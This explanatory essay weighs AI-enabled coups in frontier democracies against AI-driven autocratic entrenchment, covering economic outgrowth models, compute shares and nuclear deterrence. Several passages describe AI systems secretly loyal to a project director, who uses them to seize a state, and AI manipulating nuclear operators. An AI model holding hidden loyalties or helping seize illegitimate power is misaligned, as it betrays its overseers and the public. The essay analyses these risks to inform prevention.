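# Why seizures of power in frontier-AI democracies are judged worse than autocratic entrenchment

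## The claim and the two outcomes it compares

Writers on AI risk worry that a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state, or that a regime already ruling without free elections could use it to become very hard to remove. Some consider the takeover worse if it happens in a democracy that hosts the leading AI laboratories. One reason is that whoever controls the most capable AI systems might come to control other countries as well. The other is what would be lost along with that democracy.

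Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar write in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from the research institute Forethought, that very rapid progress in AI might give one country extreme dominance over all the others. A successful coup in the country at the frontier, "currently the US, possibly China in future", could then let its leaders effectively seize control of the rest of the world. Hadshar also writes, in a note to *Extreme power concentration*, her profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, that a power grab over the US or China could turn into world dominance if that country also led in AI. But she adds that even the most powerful government doesn't make all the important decisions today, so the path from controlling one state to controlling everything might still be long.

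Both passages describe what a coup could lead to, but neither ranks that outcome against a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson said that coups have done less damage because they have mostly struck countries that were not robust democracies. The United States has checks and balances to lose, he said, so a coup there would be very bad. This is a second reason, based on different facts from the first, to judge a frontier democracy's fall worse than an autocracy's entrenchment.

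### Seizing power

A seizure of power occurs when a person or small group takes control of a state illegitimately, either through a coup or by removing the checks on their power after being elected. People disagree about what counts as illegitimate. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, gives some tests: whether the person gained power by methods that most people recognise as fair, whether elections, courts and a free press can still constrain them, and whether they acted openly.

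The most familiar kind of seizure is the military coup. Officers send troops to a few important buildings, announce that they have won, and wait to see whether anyone resists. Davidson follows the political scientist Naunihal Singh in explaining coups by what soldiers expect to happen. Most soldiers want to avoid killing one another and to end up on the winning side, so a small force can succeed if the rest of the army believes it has already won. As examples, Hadshar cites the 60 troops who deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the 10 soldiers who carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have almost never had one.

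In an executive coup, a head of state who took office lawfully fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and moves power into the presidency until nothing restrains it. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. It is hard to say exactly when the change happened. Hadshar calls the line between ordinary democratic backsliding and an executive coup "blurry and political", so any claim about the severity of "a seizure" is blurry in the same way.

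A takeover by the head of an AI project is the speculative kind. Davidson calls it a corporate coup and finds only weak precedents, such as the American fruit company that arranged a military coup in a poor country to protect its business. He knows of no arms manufacturer that has turned its weapons on its own government, because soldiers have to operate the weapons and armies buy from several suppliers, who would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a market with one dominant AI developer could remove the need for collusion. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar illustrate the danger with an invented scenario in which the US government merges all frontier AI work into a single project in 2030. Its director gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. The armed forces come to depend on later systems that are secretly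 loyal to him, and he eventually declares himself head of state.

Some of what worries these writers falls outside the category. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours in 2026, summarises a possibility in which nobody stages a coup. Elections, laws and strikes continue, but they stop having much effect on an elite that no longer needs other people's work. That outcome could have the same reach as a coup in the same country, though no one would have seized power on a particular date.

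### Entrenching power

Autocratic entrenchment here means that an existing undemocratic regime becomes harder to remove because it uses AI for surveillance, policing, propaganda or administration. Belarus's regime became entrenched without much help from AI. Alexander Lukashenko has ruled since 1994, and he outlasted mass protests in 2020 because the security services stayed loyal to him. If AI systems did most of the watching, sorting and patrolling, a ruler like him would have fewer officers to pay and keep loyal, and fewer who could turn against him.

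"Entrenchment" also has a wider meaning that can confuse the comparison. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, make it the last of three components of an extreme risk: AI lets a few people acquire power, they use it to disempower the majority, and nobody can then meaningfully contest or reverse the new order. In this sense, a coup leader also entrenches a regime after the coup. The comparison is therefore between a new regime that goes on to entrench itself and one that was already in place. If both end up equally hard to remove, any difference in severity has to come from how far each can extend its power, what each destroyed while becoming entrenched, or how each treats the people under it.

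### Why AI matters to both

Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey, officials to carry out decisions, and workers to produce the goods and taxes that keep a state going. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar observe that even dictators depend on others, which spreads some power through society whatever its constitution. Anthropic makes the same point about both outcomes, saying that people trying to "grab or entrench" power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and that the attempt fails when enough of them refuse.

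Davidson's example of a refusal is from Ghana, where a military government handed power back to a more democratic one because of widespread dissatisfaction. The officers had the guns, but they could not run the country without the public's cooperation. Sufficiently capable AI could change this by doing the work of the people who refused. A ruler could fill ministries and armies with AI systems loyal to one person, and strikes would lose their force because nobody would need the strikers. Even the ruler's closest allies would become replaceable, which has not been true for any dictator so far.

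Davidson and his co-authors also warn of AI systems with hidden loyalties to someone outside the chain of command, and of a few people having sole access to powerful capabilities. These two dangers affect the two outcomes differently. A dictator who automates the army has less to fear from generals but has to worry about whoever built the automated systems. Davidson and his co-authors say that advanced AI could help someone seize an autocratic state as well as a democratic one. If an autocrat bought such systems from a trusted laboratory, the laboratory's director might use them to take power.

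All of this depends on AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote in April 2025. Loyal systems also become dangerous only once governments and armies have deployed them widely, which had not happened then. Hadshar lists reasons why a seizure of power might not occur. Competition could keep several developers equally matched, voters and courts could protect their own position, and someone planning a seizure might hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on its owner.

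Democracies and autocracies already use AI in ways that weaken checks on power. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, followed six deployed systems through their life cycles in countries ranging from the US to China. The features that made abuse possible included the gathering of administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment, and human overseers who failed to do their job. Six cases cannot show how common this is, but they make it hard to argue that the tools for entrenching power belong to autocracies and the tools for seizing it to democracies. AI can also make rulers less dependent on people, but this helps usurpers and incumbents alike, so it cannot explain why one outcome should be worse than the other.

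### Where the two outcomes differ

The two cases differ in the kind of country in which they happen. A frontier AI country is one whose laboratories build the most capable AI systems, which in 2026 means mainly the United States, with China close behind. The American lead extends to hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity and that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. They also report that a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, so a seizure of power in Washington would not by itself give control of the whole supply chain.

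Crossing the two outcomes with the two kinds of country gives four cases.

| | Seizure of power | Autocratic entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier AI country** | A coup in the United States, or one in China. Possible worldwide reach. A major democracy falls only in the American case. | The Chinese Communist Party uses AI to make its rule permanent. Possible worldwide reach if China takes the lead. No democracy falls. |
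| **Other country** | Venezuela's slide into authoritarian rule, or a military coup in the Sahel. Little reach. A democracy may fall, but seldom a powerful one. | Belarus or North Korea uses AI to police its people. Little reach. No democracy falls. |

The claim that a seizure is worse usually compares an American coup with entrenchment in a country like Belarus. These cases are at opposite corners of the table, so they differ in two ways at once. Reach depends on the row, because a ruler who controls the best AI systems might project power abroad and one who does not probably cannot, whether that ruler staged a coup or inherited a one-party state. The loss of a democratic counterweight, meaning a democracy or group of democracies strong enough to deter autocracies and support democracy elsewhere, depends on what the country was like beforehand. The columns only roughly track this, because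 many coups replace one unelected government with another. A coup in a small democracy would destroy something valuable to its citizens without removing much of a counterweight.

Comparisons are cleaner when only one thing changes at a time. Coups in Washington and Beijing, each at a time when that country led in AI, would have similar reach, so the difference between them would show how much losing a democracy matters. Entrenchment in Beijing and entrenchment in Minsk both leave a dictatorship where there was one before, so they differ mostly in reach.

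China complicates the claim. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name it as a possible future leader in AI, and *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the V-Dem Institute's annual survey, places it among the least democratic countries in the world, alongside Belarus and North Korea. If an American coup is so dangerous because of its reach, the same reasoning applies to a Chinese government that overtakes the United States without any coup. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he worries about. A defender of the claim can reply that a Chinese lead would still leave democracies standing elsewhere, at least at first. But that reply relies on other democracies as a counterweight, and it gives up the idea that entrenched regimes' power stays within their borders.

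The United States is also a less clear example of a democracy than it was. Nord and colleagues found that it lost its standing as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years. Their measure of the legislature's constraints on the executive fell by a third in a single year, to its lowest level in over a century, while the electoral side of the system held steady. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* explains that V-Dem still classes the country as an electoral democracy. "Having been a democracy" is therefore a matter of degree, and the more the checks weaken before a seizure of power, the less the seizure destroys. But weaker checks don't reduce the country's place at the AI frontier, or the possible reach of anyone who took it over.

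The claim about frontier democracies, as stated, is about severity, which should be kept separate from likelihood. It compares the two outcomes as though both had occurred. Multiplying the harm of each by its probability can reverse the order. Entrenchment starts ahead on likelihood, since Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, home to 74% of the world's people, whereas no one has yet staged an AI-enabled coup in a frontier country. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised the same distinction when he asked Davidson whether AI-enabled coups were worse than AI-enabled terrorism or more likely. Davidson thought a coup's effects could easily last for a very long time, and that far more people want power than want to kill everyone.

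The case for it runs through four steps.

1. Control of the leading AI country could bring economic control of the rest of the world. The thought in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is that a country or company at the technological frontier could convert a temporary advantage into permanent dominance.
2. The same lead could bring military control, if AI systems design and operate weapons that other states cannot match.
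3. When the leading democracy falls, other countries lose the power that deterred autocracies and supported democratic movements abroad.
4. The new regime could last longer than earlier dictatorships. Hadshar points out that a single global hegemon would face no external threats.

The steps rest on different assumptions. Economic and military reach require only a large enough lead in AI, whoever holds it. The counterweight step depends on the world losing a strong democracy, and that loss could matter even if the usurpers never controlled a foreign country. Durability depends on reach, because a regime is free of outside rivals only after it has beaten or absorbed them.

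## How control of one country could become economic control of the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Military strength is the obvious way to get one, but Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers an economic route. Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could grow so much faster than the others that it ended up producing nearly everything, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls the ideas speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leading country.

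### How a lead could widen by itself

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays fixed. The US economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and after a century of both growing at the same rate, it would still be about eight times as large.

Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that automates physical as well as mental work, would break this pattern. A country today can spend its output on more factories, but it can't buy a larger population to work in them. With AGI, it could spend output on chips and robots, whose work would produce more output to spend on still more chips and robots. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got larger. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

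His graphs use a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time, and k is a constant. A country's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. In an example with k = 1, two countries that don't trade or copy from each other start with 0.6 and 0.4 of world output.

| Time | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share |
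|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 1.65 | 60 | 1.18 | 98% |

The smaller country nearly triples its output over this period, but its share of the world economy becomes tiny.

The equation can't hold for long, because the larger country's output becomes infinite shortly after t = 1.65. But the argument doesn't require infinite growth. It requires output to double every couple of years, which is still very fast by historical standards. In a footnote, Davidson imagines a leader whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's. At today's growth of about 3% a year, that is a lead of 14 years. If both countries follow the same accelerating path, the rival stays 14 years behind. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times larger. Davidson finds it plausible that mature technology could allow doubling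 times of weeks.

### Trade and the threshold of half of world output

Countries do trade, and a group that trades freely grows more like one large economy than several small ones. Suppose the US has 0.25 of world output and everyone else forms a trading bloc with 0.75. Under the same equation, by t = 1 the US has grown to 0.33 and the bloc to 3, so the US share has fallen from a quarter to a tenth. Davidson concludes that a country can outgrow the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output.

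Bargaining power depends on the same threshold. A country with less than half of world output can't credibly threaten to stop trading, because its share would dwindle if it did. Davidson adds that trade has not given the US a majority of world output in the past 100 years. A country with more than half could stop trading and still win, so it could hold out for deals that kept it ahead.

No country now produces more than half of world output. Davidson puts the US share at about 25% and China's at about 20%, and he thinks a lead in AI could raise either above half. His precedent is Britain, whose share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. An eightfold rise would put the US share at 200%, so he instead multiplies US output by eight relative to the rest of the world's. This changes the ratio from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the US about 72% of world output. The same calculation changes China's ratio from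 1:4 to 8:4, giving it two-thirds.

The British precedent is weak support. It makes a large gain by a technological leader believable, but Britain's rise took four centuries, started from almost nothing, and on these figures ended far short of the threshold of half.

A group of allies would start closer to economic control of the world than a single country would. Davidson says the US and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and his footnote lists the EU at about 15%, Japan 4%, Britain 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. With the American 25%, these come to 50.5%. South Korea and Taiwan, which the footnote omits, would add something, but the majority is narrow and would disappear if the EU left.

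Cutting off trade would also be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on steps carried out in many countries, and Davidson gives the example of the US having to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, already knows. He imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. If the US had more than half of world output before the break, it would still have more than half afterwards, and if its output were doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss.

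That reasoning assumes the damage is roughly equal. Suppose the US produces 60 units of output and the rest of the world 40. If both fall by two-thirds, the US keeps its 60% share. But if US output falls by two-thirds and foreign output by only a third, the figures become 20 and about 27, and the US share drops to 43%. The relative damage depends on who holds the parts of the supply chain that are hardest to replace, and several of those are outside the United States. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more likely than a sudden one, since a leading country could bring essential industries home while its growth merely slowed.

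### Copying

Davidson says he is most uncertain about technological diffusion, the spread of a technology beyond its inventors through trade, copying, hiring or theft. Followers can buy and take apart technologies that the leader had to discover, which helped Japan and later China grow much faster than the US during the twentieth century. In AI, the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, copied and improved on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a published graph of performance against computing power made similar systems much easier to build. Buyers of access to a model can also train their own models on its output.

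Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are also outside the country that leads in AI. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to convert German factories to make robots. Competition between American AI companies might let the German firms keep most of the profit. Even if a single AI company charged monopoly prices, the robots would still be in Germany and would build the next generation of robots there. He therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the US, even if the US has a big lead in AI. But he allows that American companies might gradually buy the foreign factories, or instruct their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy anything.

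How well copying works would also depend on how fast the leader advances. If AI made the leader's research 100 times faster than today's, a rival six months behind would be missing the equivalent of 50 years of progress, and any product its engineers spent months taking apart would be obsolete before they learned to make it. But followers could copy faster too if they had good AI systems of their own or could rent the leader's. Technology should therefore spread much more when the leader sells its best systems abroad than when it keeps them at home.

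### The fear of setting a precedent

Davidson's last objection is that a winning coalition might not hold together. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of world output formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody form the first bloc.

He doesn't think the risk of a later split would stop a determined group. Some people take such risks, as coup plotters do when they break laws that would later protect them. Allies might share an ideology that makes a split unlikely, or use AI to make binding promises. The problem is easiest to solve for a single country, because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. He finds shared ideology and government control the most convincing answers.

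The objection applies more strongly to the people who carry out a coup than to a country. If a small circle seized a state, no government above it would stop half of its members from excluding the rest. The members might foresee this and refuse to start the coup, or the circle might shrink to one person.

### What a seizure of power would change

Blocking diffusion would take a large effort by the leading country's government. American companies would want to sell AI services and new machines abroad, and these sales would make the US richer in the short run. Officials would have to forbid many of them to give the US a larger share of a smaller world economy. Davidson doubts that the US as it is now could do this. Its firms compete with one another, and a ban would risk losing their customers to Chinese rivals. Many Americans would also dislike shutting out friendly democracies and making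 everyone poorer, including themselves.

A small group that seized power would probably want power for its own sake, so it might try to outgrow everyone else. If obedient AI systems ran the government and much of the economy, the group could stop the sales. A coup therefore matters to the economic argument because it could weaken the copying objection, by removing the domestic competition and dissent that would otherwise let the technology spread. It wouldn't give the US a larger economy or better AI.

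The link between seizing power in one country and controlling the world economy is weaker than it first looks, partly for reasons Davidson gives himself. The ability to stop sales abroad comes from having automated the economy, so people who took power before then would still have to work through human managers, who have every reason to keep exporting. Davidson also thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the rest of the world is for the US and its allies to extend today's export controls on AI chips until they leave authoritarian countries behind. That would not require a coup, and a government that already controls its companies closely, as China's does, might not need one either.

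Usurpers could also lose the country's allies. The democratic bloc passes half of world output only with European and other partners, who might leave a trading bloc run by a junta in Washington. A coup could then leave the US with better control over its own exports but only 25% of world output, while other countries would have a reason to trade among themselves. The usurpers would have to reach half of world output alone, perhaps through the rapid growth that Davidson thinks a lead in AI could bring. Meanwhile, foreign governments would have strong reasons to resist, and Davidson's argument leaves out what they might do.

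A takeover by the head of an AI company would avoid some of these difficulties, since a company is easier to coordinate than a country. Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. Then, before rivals caught up, it would need to own more than half of the world's productive equipment, which is worth about $400 trillion in total. If the company began with $1 trillion of self-replicating machinery and had nine months, the machinery would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that physical equipment would take about a year to double just after AGI, so he thought the scenario unlikely. He later wrote that the calculation should start at the end of a very rapid burst of AI software progress, which makes the scenario more plausible. He still considers it unlikely, partly because a government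 that saw a company gaining so much industrial strength would have strong reasons to intervene.

### RAND's model of a widening lead

Davidson argues from simple cases. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, builds a fuller model and runs it thousands of times. "Decisive economic advantage" refers to a regime in which economic feedback widens a leader's early lead until rivals cannot catch up. The term means that the leader is able to dominate, whether or not it intends to.

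The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they have deployed it, in hardware and in capital. Some forces close the gaps, mainly copying and investment by the follower. Others widen them. Better AI is worth deploying more widely, experience from deployment improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The core equation for the gap in AI quality, Δx, once the leader's initial advantages have faded, is:

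rate of change of Δx = λ·Δx + β·Δz

Here Δz is the gap in deployment and β measures how much deployment teaches the developers. The sign of λ matters most. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks by itself as the follower copies the leader, and a value of −0.14 halves it in about five years. If λ is positive, the gap grows faster as it widens. Sytsma treats that case as an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems.

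A lead can widen even when λ is negative. Deployment has its own rate of decay, λz, and response to better technology, ρ. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if β·ρ is larger than λ·λz. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, both decay rates are −0.2, so copying is fast, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The leader pulls away because β·ρ is 0.81 and λ·λz is only 0.04. A shortage of hardware doesn't necessarily help the follower, because a richer leader can buy its way out of the shortage sooner.

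Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing the parameters at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital responded to new opportunities quickly or slowly. The main outcome is a hundredfold gap in income by year 20, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year.

| Head start | Runs in which the gap closes | Runs with a hundredfold gap by year 20 |
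|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

The ranges cover slow and fast capital, and slow capital always gives fewer hundredfold gaps. In the remaining runs the model is technically diverging, but by year 20 the leader's income is on average only about 30% higher. A longer head start hardly changes how often the gap closes, and mostly enlarges the gaps that do open.

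These percentages are easy to misread as probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose for λ. Sytsma draws λ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight have a positive λ, which assumes an intelligence explosion from the start and always leads to divergence. At most 37.5% of runs could therefore have converged, and about 20% did, more than half of those that could. The model isn't an independent check on Davidson, because the upper limit of 0.50 comes partly from estimates by Daniel Eth and Davidson of how much AI could speed up software research. It also relies on Sytsma's own assumption that a quarter of the speed-up would survive copying.

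Hundredfold gaps clearly depended on an intelligence explosion, which occurred in 1,942 (96%) of the 2,024 runs that ended in such a gap. Nearly four-fifths of the roughly 2,500 runs with an explosion ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the roughly 1,500 runs without one, or about one in eighteen. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion had a 10% chance, and accepted everything else in the model, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%, against 51% in the full set of runs. Even that 13% would depend on the model's other ranges, including those for β and ρ, which run from 0 to 1 because nobody has data to narrow them.

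Sytsma also tested whether a follower could stop the process once the leader was five times richer. A strong policy of denial, combining tight controls on advanced chips with restrictions on supply chains and infrastructure, averted the hundredfold gap in 92.8% of cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 11.5% of cases with one. A weaker policy of trying to keep the leader's systems out of other countries' markets averted it in 19.3% and 0.8% of cases respectively, even at full strength. Acting earlier helped more than acting more forcefully, and strong denial worked in about a quarter of cases with an explosion when the follower began early.

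The model doesn't represent the leader's form of government, but its results still bear on what a coup would add. If AI progress feeds on itself strongly enough, the leader pulls away whether it is a democracy or a dictatorship. A seizure of power would then decide who held the advantage, which could be a great deal worse, but it would not create the advantage. If progress feeds on itself less strongly, the rate of copying matters much more, and a regime that slowed copying would move the two blocs closer to permanent divergence. In that case, other countries would also have their best chance of preventing the divergence. They could withhold chips and the machines that make them, since TSMC is Taiwanese and ASML is Dutch.

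Sytsma states that being a hundred times richer than other countries is not the same as commanding them, and that whether economic dominance becomes political or military dominance depends on institutions, deterrence and choice. The model also leaves out alliances, and it assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and does what its owners want. An economically dominant regime could buy foreign companies, make other governments depend on its AI services, or spend its wealth on weapons. But a country that resisted all of this might still govern itself, though it would be small and poor by comparison.

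### The lead in late 2026

Most published estimates of the American lead over China compare closed models, which companies sell access to, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The comparison is useful because the best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had a benchmark score that an American closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The laboratories may have had better unreleased models, so the gap between the two countries' best systems could be different.

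Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, matches closed models from six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tests. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag across 17 benchmarks of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to questions they have seen.

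All of these leads fall within the range of head starts that Sytsma simulated. But Sytsma's leader also starts ahead in deployment and hardware, while benchmarks measure only the quality of its AI. A lead of three to ten months is too short to matter much at today's pace of progress, but it would matter if AI research sped up so much that years of progress at that pace happened each month.

The American lead is far larger in computing power, or compute. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10% to China. A Taiwanese news report on the same Epoch data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts the American share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026. China received about 18% of the chips by number, but they were less powerful, partly because of export controls. In August, *US dominates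 world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that only three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres were in China.

| | Share of world output | Share of AI compute delivered since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 25% | 72% |
| China | about 20% | about 10% |
| EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia | about 25% | part of the remaining 18% or so |

Davidson's figures put the US well below half of world output, and Epoch's put it well above half of AI compute. If AI systems came to do most of the world's work, the compute share would matter more, because chips would limit how many AI workers a country could run. That is the most direct way a country with a quarter of world output could pass the threshold. A large compute share wouldn't guarantee this, since companies can rent their compute to customers in other countries, and robots and factories would still matter.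 But it explains why some advocates of democratic cooperation concentrate on chips and data centres. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead.

Although the US has acquired about seven times as much compute as China, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. At least under present conditions, a large lead in hardware produces only a modest lead in capability, and diffusion is one likely reason.

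American efforts to prevent diffusion have had mixed results. Export controls probably explain some of China's small share of compute, but chips still get through. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares customs records from 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, so this is indirect evidence of smuggling, but the gap is large.

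Models are hard to protect too. American agencies and laboratories have tried to stop distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, treats the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro after this crackdown as proof that Chinese laboratories don't depend on distillation. The model's developer had already credited the previous version's gains to original design work. One release a couple of months after the defences tightened doesn't prove this, because training may have begun before then. But if Chinese laboratories can make much of their progress independently, a regime in Washington that blocked all copying would slow them down without stopping them.

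## How control of one country could become military control of others

Sytsma cautions that a country a hundred times richer than others would not necessarily command them, so the argument needs some other means of control, and force is the obvious one. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage can rest on either wealth or force. A country has this advantage if it could dominate the others completely, even if it never does. A country that could defeat any rival but would lose several of its own cities in the process probably does not have it.

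*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes two levels of military superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue adversaries across much of the world, though their nuclear weapons would still deter it from attacking them outright. With a "strategic monopoly", it could neutralise those weapons too. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so subnuclear dominance would be enough to expose most countries to coercion. About thirty countries without nuclear weapons rely on an American promise to defend them, and after a coup in Washington, the people who seized power would decide whether to keep that promise.

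### What a usurper would take over

Introducing the Forethought study of AI-enabled coups, Davidson wrote that someone who wanted to take over the world might do best to seize the United States first, or whichever country led in superhuman AI. The state would supply an army and a nuclear arsenal, bases in dozens of countries, intelligence services, and legal power over the companies that run most of the world's cloud computing and launch most of its rockets, all of which an AI project lacks. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* similarly argues that AI companies have the data centres and the expertise but not the legitimacy or infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would need to build for a takeover would be illegal or very suspicious.

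How much of this a usurper gained would depend on the kind of seizure. An elected president who dismantles the checks on the office stays in command throughout, and foreign governments have no obvious moment to break with Washington. Officers who occupy the capital could not be sure that submarine crews and overseas commanders would obey them. Alliances are the hardest to take over, because host governments can close bases and stop sharing intelligence. A junta could order American companies to cut off foreign cloud customers, but many of the companies' data centres are abroad, where local authorities could seize them.

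### The coercive route

Amodei imagines advanced AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system more able than a Nobel laureate in most fields, working perhaps ten or more times as fast as people. If one country's military owned it and nobody else had an equivalent, he thinks a war would resemble one between humans and mice. Swarms of autonomous drones could defeat foreign armies and also follow the country's own citizens. The leader's AI could break into other countries' computer systems, and AI agents that had known each user for years could spread propaganda. He also describes a "virtual Bismarck", a strategic adviser that would combine these capabilities and handle the diplomacy.

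Other countries could build drones and cyberdefences of their own. Amodei replies that these would work only if the defenders had comparably powerful AI. If so, the outcome depends on the size of the lead and how long it lasts. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative research note, considers whether the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government, raising an army quickly and disarming other powers without bloodshed. That would require a fast, prolonged intelligence explosion that stayed inside one project, which is a stricter set of conditions than Amodei's analogy suggests. Other governments could also threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until the leading country shared its models.

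A coup could strengthen or weaken that last check. Allies who control some of the parts might threaten a junta when they would not threaten an elected American government. But a leader willing to seize power at home might also be more willing to defy them.

### Whether nuclear weapons would stop it

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. As long as an attacker expects devastating retaliation, it can't safely conquer a nuclear-armed country, no matter how good its drones are.

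Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against the country of geniuses. AI might find and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. If a takeover relied on surveillance and propaganda, there might never be a moment when a nuclear response seemed appropriate. Even if the weapons still worked, an attacker might bet that nobody would start a nuclear war over a drone swarm. He accepts that deterrence may survive but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it.

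Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed the technical side of this worry in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. They see three ways to defeat a nuclear second strike: destroy all of the other country's weapons at once, disable the systems that command them, or intercept whatever survives. They think each is extremely hard, even with much better AI.

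Submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. One can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing even one could be disastrous. Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks. AI could greatly speed up the search for these, but the defender can respond with netting, decoys and faster trucks, none of which requires advanced AI. Interception is expensive even against a weak opponent. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

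Recent research on submarines mostly supports them. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that the sensors and underwater drones that threaten submarines can also protect them, and according to Winter-Levy, he concludes that missile submarines should remain reliable for at least 20 years. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies most often cited as threats and found that only one, AI processing of passive sonar, would improve detection. He calls that advance evolutionary and considers a threat to submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. But ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) judged that submarines would probably lose their advantages within about 30 years.

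Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the main barrier to missile defence has been cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, an attacker can always add missiles for less than the defender must spend to stop them. AI that did most of the design and paperwork might cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000, which would give the defender the advantage. He thinks that by the mid-2030s a country with a large AI lead could afford surveillance and interception on a scale that nobody has attempted, while its rivals still paid the old prices.

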